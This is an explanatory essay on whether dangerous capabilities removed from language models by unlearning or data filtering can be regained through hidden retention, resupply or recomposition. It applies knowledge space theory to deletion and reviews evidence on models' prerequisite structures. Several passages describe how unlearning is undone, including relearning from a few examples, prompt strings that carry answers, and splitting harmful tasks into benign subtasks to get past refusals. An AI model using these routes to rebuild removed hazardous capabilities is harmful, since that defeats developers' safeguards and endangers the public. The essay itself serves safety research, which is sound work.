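# Can a capability removed from an AI model be rebuilt from the harmless knowledge that remains?

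## How capabilities are removed and how they can come back

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and some of what they learn could help people do serious harm. Developers therefore try to remove certain capabilities, either by altering a model after training or by keeping certain texts out of its training data. Both methods leave most of the ordinary knowledge on which a dangerous capability depends. A model that has lost a hazardous piece of chemistry still has school chemistry, arithmetic and some ability to reason. Whether the model, or a person using it, can rebuild the lost capability from what remains is an open question in AI safety, and the answer limits how much protection removal can give.

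*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example from the Harry Potter novels. Suppose a developer removes from a model the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The model may still have two other facts: Arthur and Molly Weasley are Ron's parents, and they are Ginny's parents too. Anyone who has both facts and understands the word "sibling" can work out the one that was removed.

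### Capabilities and dual-use knowledge

A capability is a type of task that a model, or a person using it, can carry out reliably. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, adds that a capability comes in degrees of competence and holds under specific conditions. Reliability matters because a single success may be luck. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) therefore averages a model's score over many similar questions and many phrasings of them. It counts the capability as present only if the average stays well above a baseline and is stable under small changes in wording. It also separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through further training.

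Developers treat a capability as dangerous when it could substantially help people cause grave harm. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) begins from that decision and from similar warnings by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's wording concerns what people could do with the model, not which facts it contains.

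Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful applications. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of laboratory protocols in biology, some of which are equally useful for harmless and harmful projects. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that customers highly value strong coding skills, which could also be used in offensive cyber operations.

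*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes knowledge from capability. A developer can usually identify a piece of knowledge, such as a fact, and try to delete it. A capability arises from many pieces of knowledge working together, perhaps from several fields, and is spread more widely through the model. It is much harder to list everything a capability draws on, and the developer will want to keep some of that knowledge.

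### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

The most familiar safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. People rate the model's answers or write better ones, and further training on this feedback makes the model more likely to decline. Adversarial training extends this by including known tricks for getting around refusals. These methods change how the model uses its knowledge but don't remove that knowledge, so the capability is still intact when a trick succeeds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a public effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

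Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge. The developer prepares a forget set, which holds examples of the unwanted material, and a retain set, which holds examples of what the model should keep. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, write the usual objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, as

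L_unlearn = L_forget + λ · L_retain

L_forget is small when the model no longer reproduces the unwanted material, and L_retain is small when the model still does well on the rest. The number λ sets the balance between them. Methods differ mainly in L_forget. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the unwanted text becomes less probable. Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between question and answer) towards random noise when the unwanted topic comes up.

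Unlearning is meant to remove a capability and leave everything else untouched, but it tends to fall short of both aims. Hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary, sentence patterns and lines of reasoning, so unlearning the hazardous ones also damages harmless scientific competence, according to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026). Barez and colleagues argue that the usual methods mostly mask a capability and leave the neural patterns behind it largely unchanged.

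In data filtering, the developer leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues search documents for suspicious terms and can pass the flagged ones to a second program that judges their content. The model still learns whatever the remaining documents teach, and it can use new information that a user provides. Training sets are so large that nobody can be certain that every copy of a text has been caught, and a developer who decides to filter after training has to train a new model from scratch.

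### Four ways back

If a developer removes a capability and a later test finds it in the model again, the result alone does not show how it got there.

When a removed capability comes back, the knowledge behind it may have been hidden in the model all along. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this can happen. It treats a model as a backbone, which builds internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Unlearning can make the decoder insensitive to a topic, so that the output carries almost no information about it. The internal representations still contain some, because the amount has a lower bound above zero that depends only on the backbone, and changes to the decoder can't lower it.

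Researchers disagree about how often real unlearning methods erase knowledge and how often they only suppress it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes most gradient-based methods as suppression of behaviour, which may leave the knowledge in place. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes two widely used methods as erasure because no prompt, password or other trigger brought the capability back without a change to the model. A readout of the model's internals also looked the same as for items the model did not know. But this is a weak test of erasure, and the same paper acknowledges that light further training can restore some of the knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which a model, after unlearning, correctly answered 29.9 percent of a set of biology questions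 with four options each, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. After further training on five examples from the material it was supposed to keep, it scored 62.4 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. Five examples are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers to hundreds of other questions, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the model after unlearning.

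Resupply is a different route, in which someone provides the removed material again, by training or in the prompt, and the model regains the capability from it. Sometimes this is obvious, as when the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could answer questions on the missing subject because the prompt included a passage with the answer. It can also happen unnoticed during a test. Feng and colleagues examined a kind of test that places a computed string of 100 tokens, or word fragments, before each question. They estimated that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information. Getting 55 percent of some 1,300 four-option questions right takes about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore have held the answers needed for that score, though this does not prove that it did.

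Training on harmless material can mislead in a similar way. When Feng and colleagues trained a model on quiz questions about some invented authors, its score also rose on questions about other invented authors that the training hadn't covered. The model had apparently learned patterns in how the questions were made. Feng and colleagues conclude that a test of unlearning should give the model as little information as possible, whether in the prompt or through further training.

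Recomposition means regaining a removed capability by combining retained knowledge, without being given the removed material again. For example, a model recomposes a fact when it infers how the Weasleys are related from who their parents are. In an overview of open problems, Barez and colleagues warn that models may also recompose particular routes in chemical synthesis, or skills in computer security, from benign knowledge that unlearning left behind. Their warning is an argument about what could happen. The more direct tests use less dangerous subjects, such as family trees and textbook algorithms.

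A person can also do the recomposing with the model's help. In the family example from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), an outsider extracts two retained facts from the model and deduces the deleted one, so the model doesn't have to combine them itself. People may be able to do the same with larger tasks, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that some harmful tasks can be split into subtasks that are each benign. This is weaker evidence for recomposition than it may seem, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such splitting as a way to get around refusals, and a model that merely refuses still has the whole capability. After a real removal, the important measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise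 use.

Only recomposition, in which the model or a person rebuilds a capability from the harmless knowledge that remains, shows whether that knowledge is enough. If the capability returns because the removed knowledge was only hidden, the remedy is a better method of removal. If someone supplied the knowledge again, the remedy is to control access to the material, though O'Brien and colleagues observe that where a search tool can find the missing text, a person could usually have found it without the model. Even if removal were flawless and the dangerous documents were locked away, recomposition would still be possible, and the developer would have to delete some of the harmless knowledge as well or rely on other safeguards.

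A test of whether a model can rebuild removed knowledge proves little if it cannot distinguish rebuilt knowledge from knowledge that was only hidden. If a model still answers that Ron and Ginny are siblings, it may have inferred this from facts about their parents or remembered it. Zhao and colleagues, who made models forget well-known algorithms and then asked for them again, treat the success rate as an approximate upper bound on reinvention, since unlearning does not guarantee that all the knowledge is gone. Researchers can get clearer evidence from a model that never saw the material because it was filtered out of the training data. They can also delete the facts about the parents and check whether the model still says Ron and Ginny are siblings, though this works only if the second deletion does not damage the model more widely. A failure to rebuild knowledge is also hard to interpret,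 because unlearning may have impaired the model's reasoning.

### Separable or interconnected?

Some people think a developer can remove dangerous knowledge from a model and leave the rest of a field whole, because the dangerous part is small. O'Brien and colleagues give the best reason for thinking so. They argue that scientific and technical facts are precise, and that a model learns them from a small subset of its training documents and has nowhere else to get them if those documents are removed. They contrast this with tendencies such as toxic language, which need no precise knowledge and which filtering does not reliably prevent. Their own filtered models showed no detectable loss in unrelated abilities. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a similar pattern, in which filtering may work better against complex harmful behaviour, such as help with developing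 weapons, than against simple behaviour, such as writing offensive text. A plausible explanation is that a complex task needs many exact pieces of knowledge and fails when one is missing.

The other view is that knowledge is too interconnected for this. Suppose facts A and B together imply fact C, and a developer wants a model to lose only C. Deleting A or B would work, but the developer wants to keep both, and each may follow from other facts. Switching off the model's ability to draw inferences would make it useless. The developer could instead try to train the model not to combine A with B while still drawing every other inference. But neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so this kind of exception is hard to teach. The likely result is either a shallow block that is easy to bypass or damage to much more than C. The argument gets stronger as models get better at reasoning, because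 they can work out more conclusions without being taught them.

There is some evidence that removing supporting facts along with the target facts damages neighbouring knowledge. Wang and colleagues had models unlearn facts about the Harry Potter characters, first alone and then together with all the supporting facts the researchers had found. With one method, a model that unlearned only the target facts still gave its original answer to 93 percent of questions about neighbouring facts, compared with 20 percent when it unlearned the supporting facts too.

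The arguments for interconnection and for separability each rest on examples that suit them. Kinship ties follow from other kinship ties by definition, so a family tree is close to the best possible case for interconnection. Practical knowledge is often harder to derive. A cook who understands the chemistry of baking still needs a recipe or a number of failed cakes, because general principles do not fix the quantities. On the separability side, filtering shows that a developer can remove certain documents from the training data with little loss of other abilities, but it does not show that nobody could work out their contents from the documents that remain.

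The disagreement is therefore about which items of knowledge are enough to rebuild which others, and how many separate routes lead to the same item. A developer who blocks one route achieves little unless it was the only one. Knowledge space theory, a mathematical account of which knowledge presupposes which, can be used to write these routes down.

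## Prerequisites in knowledge space theory

Knowledge space theory describes mathematically what a person knows in a subject and is ready to learn next. The mathematician Jean-Paul Doignon and the psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne founded it with a paper in 1985. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) trace it to their dissatisfaction with tests that reduce competence to a number. Two students with the same score on the SAT, an American college admission test, may know quite different things. Doignon and Falmagne wanted a test that would show exactly which types of problem a student can solve. Their theory is used in ALEKS, a tutoring program for mathematics and a few other subjects that millions of students have used.

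Doignon and Falmagne developed their theory with teaching in mind. It exactly defines prerequisites and alternative routes to the same item. Although the theory does not cover deleting knowledge, we can use these definitions to work out what a deletion would do.

### Items, states and the surmise relation

An item is a type of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients, and solving x² − x − 12 = 0 is one instance of it. All the items in a subject form its domain, written Q. A knowledge state is the set of items a learner has mastered, and a knowledge structure consists of the domain and all the possible states. The possible states always include the empty set, for a learner who has mastered no items, and Q itself, for one who has mastered them all.

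Most sets of items are not states, because hardly anyone masters advanced items without the simpler ones. Eppstein's *Upright-Quad Drawing of st-Planar Learning Spaces* cites a finding that 50 questions in high school mathematics gave between about 900 and a few thousand states, out of more than a thousand trillion possible subsets.

The surmise relation records when one can infer mastery of one item from mastery of another. Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues (1990), in *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces*, illustrate it with five school problems. One is a word problem that gives Edwin's age and asks for Gwendolyn's, with fractions linking the two. If a student solves it, a teacher can safely surmise that the student can also multiply whole numbers, decimals and fractions. In symbols, q ≾ r means that one can infer mastery of q from mastery of r. The relation is a quasi-order, which means that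 q ≾ q for every item, and that if q ≾ r and r ≾ s, then q ≾ s. In a first sketch of the ordering for the five problems, only 10 of the 32 possible sets of problems are states.

The inference need not be logical. Falmagne and colleagues give the example that a student who can name five of the nine US Supreme Court judges most likely also knows the vice president's name, although no fact about the court implies it. The surmise relation therefore describes which combinations of knowledge occur in some population of learners. It may reflect the difficulty of the items or the order in which people usually encounter them.

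A theorem that Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1937 connects the ordering to the states. Starting from an ordering, one can write down the states with this rule:

K is a state if and only if, whenever r is in K and q ≾ r, q is also in K.

The states determine the ordering, because q ≾ r holds exactly when every state that contains r also contains q. Birkhoff's theorem gives a one-to-one correspondence between the quasi-orders on Q and the families of states that include the empty set and Q and are closed under union and intersection. Closed means that, for any states in the family, the set of items that appear in at least one of them is also a state, and so is the set of items that appear in all of them. A teacher who knows all the prerequisites therefore has the same information as one who knows all the possible states.

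### Items with several clauses

Such an ordering gives each item exactly one set of prerequisites, which is too strict. Falmagne and colleagues point out that a student who can solve three linear equations in three unknowns may have learned to use determinants, invert a matrix, or add and subtract the equations. A correct solution alone doesn't show which method the student learned.

The problem is the requirement that every intersection of states be a state. Suppose Ann solves systems of linear equations only with matrices, and Ben solves them only by adding and subtracting equations. The items they share include solving the systems but neither method, and no real student would be in that state. So Doignon and Falmagne dropped the requirement for intersections. They kept the one for unions because, if a group of students taught one another for long enough, one of them could end up knowing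 everything that anyone in the group knew. A knowledge structure in which every union of states is a state is called a knowledge space.

In a knowledge space an item can have several clauses. A clause for an item q is a minimal state containing q, which means that no smaller state inside it also contains q. By convention the clause includes q itself, so the prerequisites are whatever is left when one takes q out. Clauses obey three rules:

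- Every clause for q contains q.
- If a clause for q contains another item, it also contains a whole clause for that item.
- No clause for q lies inside another clause for q.

A domain together with clauses that follow these rules is a surmise system. The clauses determine the states, since a set K of items is a state exactly when it contains at least one clause for each of its items. Doignon and Falmagne proved in 1985 that surmise systems on a finite domain correspond one-to-one with knowledge spaces on that domain. This extends Birkhoff's result to items that people can reach in more than one way.

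Doignon and Falmagne illustrate the theory with ten items from the beginning algebra course in ALEKS. Of the 1,024 possible sets of these items, 34 are states. The items have the following clauses.

| Item | Type of problem | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| a | Quotients of expressions with exponents | {a,g,h,i} |
| b | Multiplying two binomials | {b,g,h,i} |
| c | Plotting a point in the coordinate plane | {c} |
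| d | Writing the equation of a line from its slope and a point | all items except a and e; all except b and e; all except e and f |
| e | Word problem using a system of linear equations | all ten items |
| f | Graphing a line from its equation | {c,f,g,h,i,j}, {a,b,c,f,g,h,i} |
| g | Multiplying a decimal by a whole number | {g} |
| h | Adding integers | {h,i}, {g,h} |
| i | Equivalent fractions | {i} |
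| j | Graphing integer functions | {c,g,h,i,j} |

Item f, graphing a line from its equation, has two clauses, both of which contain c, g, h and i. Beyond these four, a student needs either j, practice in graphing integer functions, or both a and b, exercises in handling algebraic expressions. The surmise relation alone does not capture this choice. It puts only c, g, h and i below f, because they are the only other items in every state that contains f, but a student with just those four is not ready for f.

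### Learning one item at a time

A learning space is a knowledge structure that satisfies two further axioms. Let K and L be any two states where L contains everything in K and more.

Learning smoothness means that there is a chain of states K = K₀ ⊂ K₁ ⊂ … ⊂ Kₚ = L in which each state has exactly one more item than the state before it.

Learning consistency: if q is an item such that K ∪ {q} is a state, then L ∪ {q} is also a state.

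Smoothness means that if one state contains another, a student can get from the smaller to the larger by mastering one item at a time. Consistency means that if a student is ready to learn an item, any student who knows all that the first one knows and more is also ready to learn it, unless they already know it. In Eppstein's words, "learning one concept cannot interfere with the ability to learn a different concept". Every learning space is a knowledge space, so unions of states are also states. Mathematicians had already studied the same structures, under the name antimatroids, for reasons unrelated to education.

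Consistency implies that if a learner could pick up the removed item from a small set of remaining items, a learner who keeps those items and others can pick it up too. This is a problem for anyone who wants to remove knowledge, because leaving more harmless knowledge in place can never make the removed item harder to relearn.

A state K has two fringes. The outer fringe contains each item q outside K for which K ∪ {q} is also a state, and these are the items the learner is ready to learn next. The inner fringe contains each item in K whose removal leaves a state. For a student in the state {c,g,h,i,j}, the outer fringe is {a,b,f}. The inner fringe is {j}, because j depends on each of the other four items. In a learning space, the two fringes together identify the state, so a teacher can use two fairly short lists to describe a student who has mastered hundreds of items.

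ALEKS tests a student with at most about 30 questions, estimates the student's state and lets the student choose an item from its outer fringe to learn next. Doignon and Falmagne report that students learned the chosen item about 93 percent of the time, a median for elementary school mathematics based on 1,940,473 learning occasions. In *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (2021), Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues give newer results from the company behind ALEKS. In data from 2016 to 2019, the success rate was 81 percent in sixth-grade mathematics, 84 percent in a first high school algebra course and 94 percent in college algebra. The researchers suspect the differences have more to do with the students' age and motivation than with the quality of the orderings. In the sixth-grade course, only 4 percent of attempts were outright failures, and students left most of the other unsuccessful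 attempts unfinished.

Success here means learning with help. The student reads a worked explanation, then tries fresh instances of the problem with feedback, and can go back to an explanation at any time. Success usually requires five points, and a wrong answer loses one. The program doesn't offer items beyond a student's fringe, so there is no comparison with students who tried them. The high success rates fit the claim that students with the listed prerequisites are ready for the item, but they are much weaker evidence that students without them would have failed.

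### Deleting items from the algebra example

Suppose a student has mastered all ten algebra items and someone deletes f, graphing a line, from the student's mind. The nine items left do not form a state because they include e, the word problem. The only clause for e is the whole domain, so under the theory no student can do e without f. A student can still do d, writing the equation of a line, without f because the third clause for d does not contain f.

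To find what is left after any deletion, one removes the deleted items, then repeatedly removes every item that no longer has an intact clause, until no more items can be removed. The result is the largest state without the deleted items. It is unique because the union of two such states would be a larger state that also lacks the deleted items.

Applying this procedure to f also removes e and leaves {a,b,c,d,g,h,i,j}. The outer fringe of that state is {f}, so f is the only item the student is ready to learn next.

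Deleting a prerequisite along with f may not make f harder to relearn. Suppose the censor also deletes item j, graphing integer functions, which is the closest in subject to f. This removes d and e as well, since every clause for d contains j, and leaves {a,b,c,g,h,i}. Those six items are exactly the prerequisites in the second clause for f, so f is still one step away, even though the censor has given up two more items, d and j. To block both routes, the censor would have to delete a or b too. If a is deleted, the student is left with {b,c,g,h,i} and needs two steps, either a and then f or j and then f.

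Deleting item c, plotting a point, blocks both routes to f but leaves f only two steps away. The deletion also removes d, e, f and j, so only half the domain, {a,b,g,h,i}, remains. The student can relearn c first, because it has no prerequisites among the ten items, and is then ready for f by the second clause. A deletion can therefore do great damage to what depends on an item and still delay the item's return very little.

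No deletion from this domain can put f more than six steps away. Even a student who knows none of the ten items can reach it in six, because the smaller of its two clauses has six items. More generally, learning smoothness means that, within the theory, removing an item puts it more steps away but never makes it unreachable. From whatever state remains after a deletion, a chain of states leads back up to full mastery, adding one item at a time, and the deleted item must be added somewhere along the way.

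This result follows from the assumptions that full mastery is a state and that learners can always advance one item at a time. These are reasonable for a school course, which is made up of things students do learn, but they are not evidence that an AI model will regain a particular capability after someone removes it. Distance also counts items rather than effort, so a single step might take one student an afternoon and another a year. Each step also needs a lesson, and if no textbook or teacher covers f, a student can remain one step away from it indefinitely.

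Deleting f from a model also may not remove e. The states describe combinations of knowledge that students reach by learning, and a technique for altering a model could produce other combinations, such as a model that can solve the word problem but can't graph a line. Cosyn and colleagues studied forgetting in students by testing them on items they had learned up to about ten weeks earlier. For items at the inner edge of a student's state, the share of correct answers fell to roughly 60 percent. It stayed at about 80 percent for items several layers further in, on which much of the student's other knowledge rested. People seem to forget first the items that little else depends on, whereas a developer may want to remove something that other knowledge rests on. Experiments are needed to find out whether models follow the ordering at all.

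### Readiness to learn and ability to derive

The surmise relation lets us infer prerequisites from an advanced item, but not the reverse. A student who can graph a line has all the items in at least one of the two clauses for f, but a student with all of those prerequisites may never have seen a line graphed. In a learning space, removing an item from any of its clauses leaves a knowledge state, so for every item there can be a learner who has all the prerequisites but not the item itself.

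The ALEKS data give a rough idea of how often students can solve problems they are ready to learn but haven't been taught. Each test includes one extra problem, chosen at random, whose answer does not affect the result. In a placement test for new college students, Cosyn and colleagues looked at the extra problems just outside each student's estimated state. Most of these would have been in the outer fringe, and some slightly beyond it. Students answered about 27 percent of them correctly, compared with about 70 percent of the problems just inside the state. Some of the correct answers outside the state must have come from students who already knew the item and whose state the test had underestimated, and others may have come from students who half remembered it from school, so the share who worked out a new type of problem on the spot was probably smaller than 27 percent. With explanations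 and practice, most students learn the items in their outer fringe. The difference is large, although the figures are not strictly comparable because one counts a single answer and the other allows repeated attempts.

If a student loses f and a teacher explains it again, the student has regained it by resupply. Recomposition would require the student to work out how to graph a line from plotting points and the other items that remain. The theory measures how many lessons away f is, but not whether the student could learn it without them. The same distinction applies to a person using a model that lacks f. The model can teach all the prerequisites until the person is ready for f, but somebody still has to find the last step elsewhere or work it out.

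Logical deduction is different because premises do yield their conclusion, as with the parents and siblings in the Weasley family. The two conditions point in opposite directions:

prerequisites: if f is in K, then some clause for f lies inside K

deduction: if A and B together imply C, and both are in K, then C is in K

Deduction also breaks the rule about unions. {A} and {B} are both possible states, since one person may know only A and another only B. But their union {A, B} is not a possible state for someone who reasons perfectly, because that person would also deduce C.

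Falmagne and colleagues discuss a case of this kind as an objection to their own theory. Suppose that item 1 requires skills p and q, item 2 requires r and s, and item 3 requires p and r. A learner who has mastered items 1 and 2 has all four skills and can therefore also do item 3. Nobody can be in the state {1, 2}, but a knowledge space would have to include it. Falmagne and colleagues reply that a few such "fictitious" states do no harm, because the purpose is to describe the students who exist, and a state that fits nobody will go unused.

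This is a good answer for testing students, but in removal the fictitious state is the one the developer is trying to create. A developer who tries to delete item 3 and keep items 1 and 2 will fail as long as skills p and r remain, because they are enough to rebuild item 3. Deleting p or r would work, but it would also remove item 1 or item 2. The surmise relation does not show this problem, because items 1 and 2 are not prerequisites of item 3. A learner with only p and r can do item 3 but neither of the others. A developer who looked only at prerequisites would therefore overlook items 1 and 2, even though a learner who can do both has the skills to rebuild item 3.

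The more recent *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) models both what a learner has acquired so far and what the learner could reach. It defines a learner, which may be a person or a neural network, by a set of axioms, which are the concepts the learner has from the start, and a set of expansion rules. An expansion rule S ⇒ c means that a learner who has every concept in the finite set S can gain access to c. Applying the rules until nothing new appears gives the closure of what the learner knows. The closure of the axioms is the learner's horizon, which contains everything the learner could ever reach.

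In one example the only axiom is counting, and there are three rules: counting is a prerequisite for addition, addition for spatial arrays (objects laid out in rows and columns), and addition and arrays together for multiplication. Taşkesen's learner gains a concept only when a lesson on it arrives and its prerequisites are already in place, and a lesson that comes too early is lost as noise. A learner who has counting, addition and arrays therefore still lacks multiplication until someone teaches it, whereas a logician would apply all three rules at once and credit the learner with multiplication from the beginning.

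What the closure contains thus depends on whether the learner can apply the rules unaided. If so, it contains everything the learner could recompose. If each application needs a lesson, it contains only what someone could teach the learner, and anyone who wants to prevent that can try to withhold the lessons. Taşkesen's model requires lessons and assumes that at least one exists for every target concept. That assumption is natural for teaching, but a developer who filters training data hopes to make it false.

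The model is otherwise close to that of Doignon and Falmagne. Taşkesen proves that if the horizon is finite, the sets of concepts a learner can acquire one at a time form a learning space, with the axioms in place of the empty set. Taşkesen also proves that suitable axioms and rules can generate any such space. When the learner knows the teacher's target concept, the chance of success is zero if there are fewer lessons than steps to the target, and a well-chosen sequence is certain to succeed once there are enough. In the algebra example, after c was deleted, two lessons could restore f but one could not.

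Taşkesen allows for concepts that a learner can never reach. Somebody blind from birth can learn which wavelengths people call purple and which objects are purple, but lessons cannot give them the visual experience. Lessons also cannot add axioms or rules, because these represent the learner's fixed make-up. If unlearning damaged a model's ability to draw certain inferences, that would be most like losing a rule, and a concept could then fall outside the horizon. Such damage would probably put harmless concepts out of reach too.

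### Limits of the theory

Knowledge space theory treats mastery as all or nothing. Its simplest statistical version allows for slips and lucky guesses but gives each item a fixed rate of both. It therefore predicts that the share of correct answers jumps once at the edge of a student's state and is level on either side. Cosyn and colleagues found that the share instead rises gradually, from near zero for items far outside the state to 27 percent just outside it and 70 percent just inside, and keeps rising for items further in. Errors in estimating the states explain some of this, as they acknowledge, but mastery probably also comes in degrees. Falmagne and colleagues had argued that one can always split an item into finer ones, for instance by asking whether the student solves it within 30 seconds. This keeps mastery of each item all or nothing but makes the list of items longer. For an AI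 model, the choice of threshold could decide whether a removal counts as a success, and a removal that lowers a score from 90 to 30 percent may leave much of the capability in place.

The theory also needs a complete list of items and reliable knowledge of their clauses. To find the clauses, researchers ask teachers questions such as whether a student who has failed every item in a group is practically certain to fail another item. Ten items give 5,110 useful questions, and the number roughly doubles with each item added, although the answers to some settle many others. Doignon and Falmagne consider teachers reliable only when the group consists of a single item. Such answers yield a plain ordering, with one set of prerequisites for each item, so they don't show alternative routes. The ALEKS team looked for those routes in the test results of very large numbers of students. By 2015 it had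 done this for pairs of failed items, which eliminated 99 percent of the false states, but had not yet gone on to groups of three.

Mistakes in the list of clauses matter more for removal than for teaching. A tutoring program that misses one of the ways to learn an item makes some students wait longer than necessary for it, whereas a developer who misses one may underestimate how easily the removed capability can be rebuilt. Data on past students can reveal only the routes those students took, and someone with a different background, or with a strong incentive to get around the removal, may take another.

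All the evidence on fringes and success rates comes from human learners, most of whom followed a school curriculum. Taşkesen describes a second learner who, like the first, starts from counting but masters arrays before addition. Both end up with multiplication, but a first lesson on addition would help one and be wasted on the other. An AI model learns from a huge collection of text rather than a school curriculum, and its clauses may differ from a student's. A developer therefore cannot assume that an item taught first in school also supports the later ones in a model.

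## School mathematics: do models follow the human order of prerequisites?

Mathematics is a good subject for testing whether AI models follow the human order of prerequisites, because teachers have worked out that order in detail and there are large records of students' answers. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) compared eight language models with 18,066 students on 4,118 questions. The models often answered an advanced question correctly but failed simpler ones that the curriculum places before it. If models don't follow the human order, a developer can't use a school curriculum to predict how deleting a capability will affect a model.

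### From a curriculum to prerequisites between questions

The questions and answers come from a Chinese online learning platform. *Language Model Can Do Knowledge Tracing* (2024) describes the students as third-graders. Cui and colleagues used an English translation and left out duplicates and any question with a picture.

Cui and colleagues took the order of prerequisites from New York State's mathematics standards, because the records don't show which questions depend on which. The standards divide the subject into 480 concepts and link each one to its prerequisites. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each question and pick the concepts needed to solve it. They counted question p as a prerequisite of question q only if every concept in p is a prerequisite of some concept in q. Most questions involve a single concept, so this usually means looking up one pair of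 concepts in the standards. On average, a question has 16.4 prerequisite questions.

Cui and colleagues argue that this ordering should apply to any reliable reasoner, since mathematical logic is the same for everyone. In their example, a model that fails at 3 + 3 but succeeds at 3 × 3 has probably memorised the second answer or matched a pattern. This is reasonable, though children also memorise their times tables. Logic also doesn't determine every link in a curriculum. Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, note that some prerequisites reflect the operations a task requires, while others reflect only the order in which a school teaches the subject.

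### The prerequisite satisfaction ratio

For each question q that a learner answers correctly, Cui and colleagues calculate a prerequisite satisfaction ratio:

PSR(q) = prerequisites of q that the learner also answers correctly / all prerequisites of q

Suppose a problem about sharing boxes of apples among several classes has four prerequisites, all on simple multiplication and division. A student who solves the problem and three of its prerequisites has a ratio of 3/4. If a learner's correct answers formed a knowledge state under the curriculum's ordering, every ratio would be 1. In practice, lucky guesses and careless slips lower the ratio, so Cui and colleagues use the students' ratios as the baseline for judging models.

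| Learner | Questions correct | Average ratio | Correct answers with a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.7% | 29.9% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.6% | 79.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1% | 82.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9% | 86.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |
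| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% |

(The average gives every prerequisite equal weight.)

When students answered a question correctly, they also had all its prerequisites right 72.7 percent of the time. For the best model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the figure was only 48.2 percent, although the model was much more accurate than the students overall.

The ratio rises with accuracy, even for a learner whose knowledge has no structure. If mistakes fell at random, the learner would get prerequisites right as often as any other question, and the average ratio would equal the learner's accuracy. The four most accurate models are close to this, with average ratios at most 1.5 percentage points above their accuracy. A correct answer to an advanced question is therefore hardly any evidence that one of these models can also answer its prerequisites. The students' average ratio is 14 percentage points above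 their accuracy, which looks like strong evidence that students follow the order of prerequisites and the models don't.

### Is the comparison with students fair?

Each model answered every question in the study, but the students did not. *Personalized Exercise Recommendation with Semantically-Grounded Knowledge Tracing* (2025) reports that the full dataset contains over 5.5 million answers to 7,652 questions, or about 300 answers per student, so a typical student attempted only about 4 percent of the questions. Cui and colleagues do not explain how they counted prerequisites that a student never attempted. They can't have counted them all as failures, because the students' ratios would then be close to zero.

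If they left these questions out, many students had only a few prerequisites to get right, which makes a perfect ratio much easier to reach. A learner with a 92.5 percent chance of getting each question right would get two right 86 percent of the time, but all sixteen only 29 percent of the time. With so few prerequisites, one or two mistakes would also often bring a student's ratio down to zero, but fewer than 0.01 percent of the human ratios were below 0.2. Cui and colleagues may therefore have pooled the students in some way, as they did in another part of the study, where a group of students "knew" a question if more than half of them answered it correctly. Pooling would also favour the students, since a question that 60 percent of them could answer would count as fully known. Part of the gap between 72.7 and 48.2 percent may therefore come from how Cui and colleagues counted correct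 answers.

The concept labels are another source of error. Cui and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand and found that GPT-4.1-mini had labelled 317 of them (79.3 percent) correctly. One imperfect label was for a question about trees planted every 4 metres along a 24-metre road, with none at either end. The model labelled it as a question about measuring length, but the difficulty is counting the gaps and leaving out the ends. With this label, a learner who answers six trees instead of five would seem to be missing a prerequisite for later work on measurement.

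Cui and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the correctly labelled questions and found a similar gap. Students had a perfect ratio on 81.6 percent of their correct answers and the best model on 55.7 percent, a gap of about 26 points compared with 25 before. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Both shares rose because these questions have fewer prerequisites, 7.7 on average, which confirms that the measure depends heavily on how many prerequisites a learner has to satisfy.

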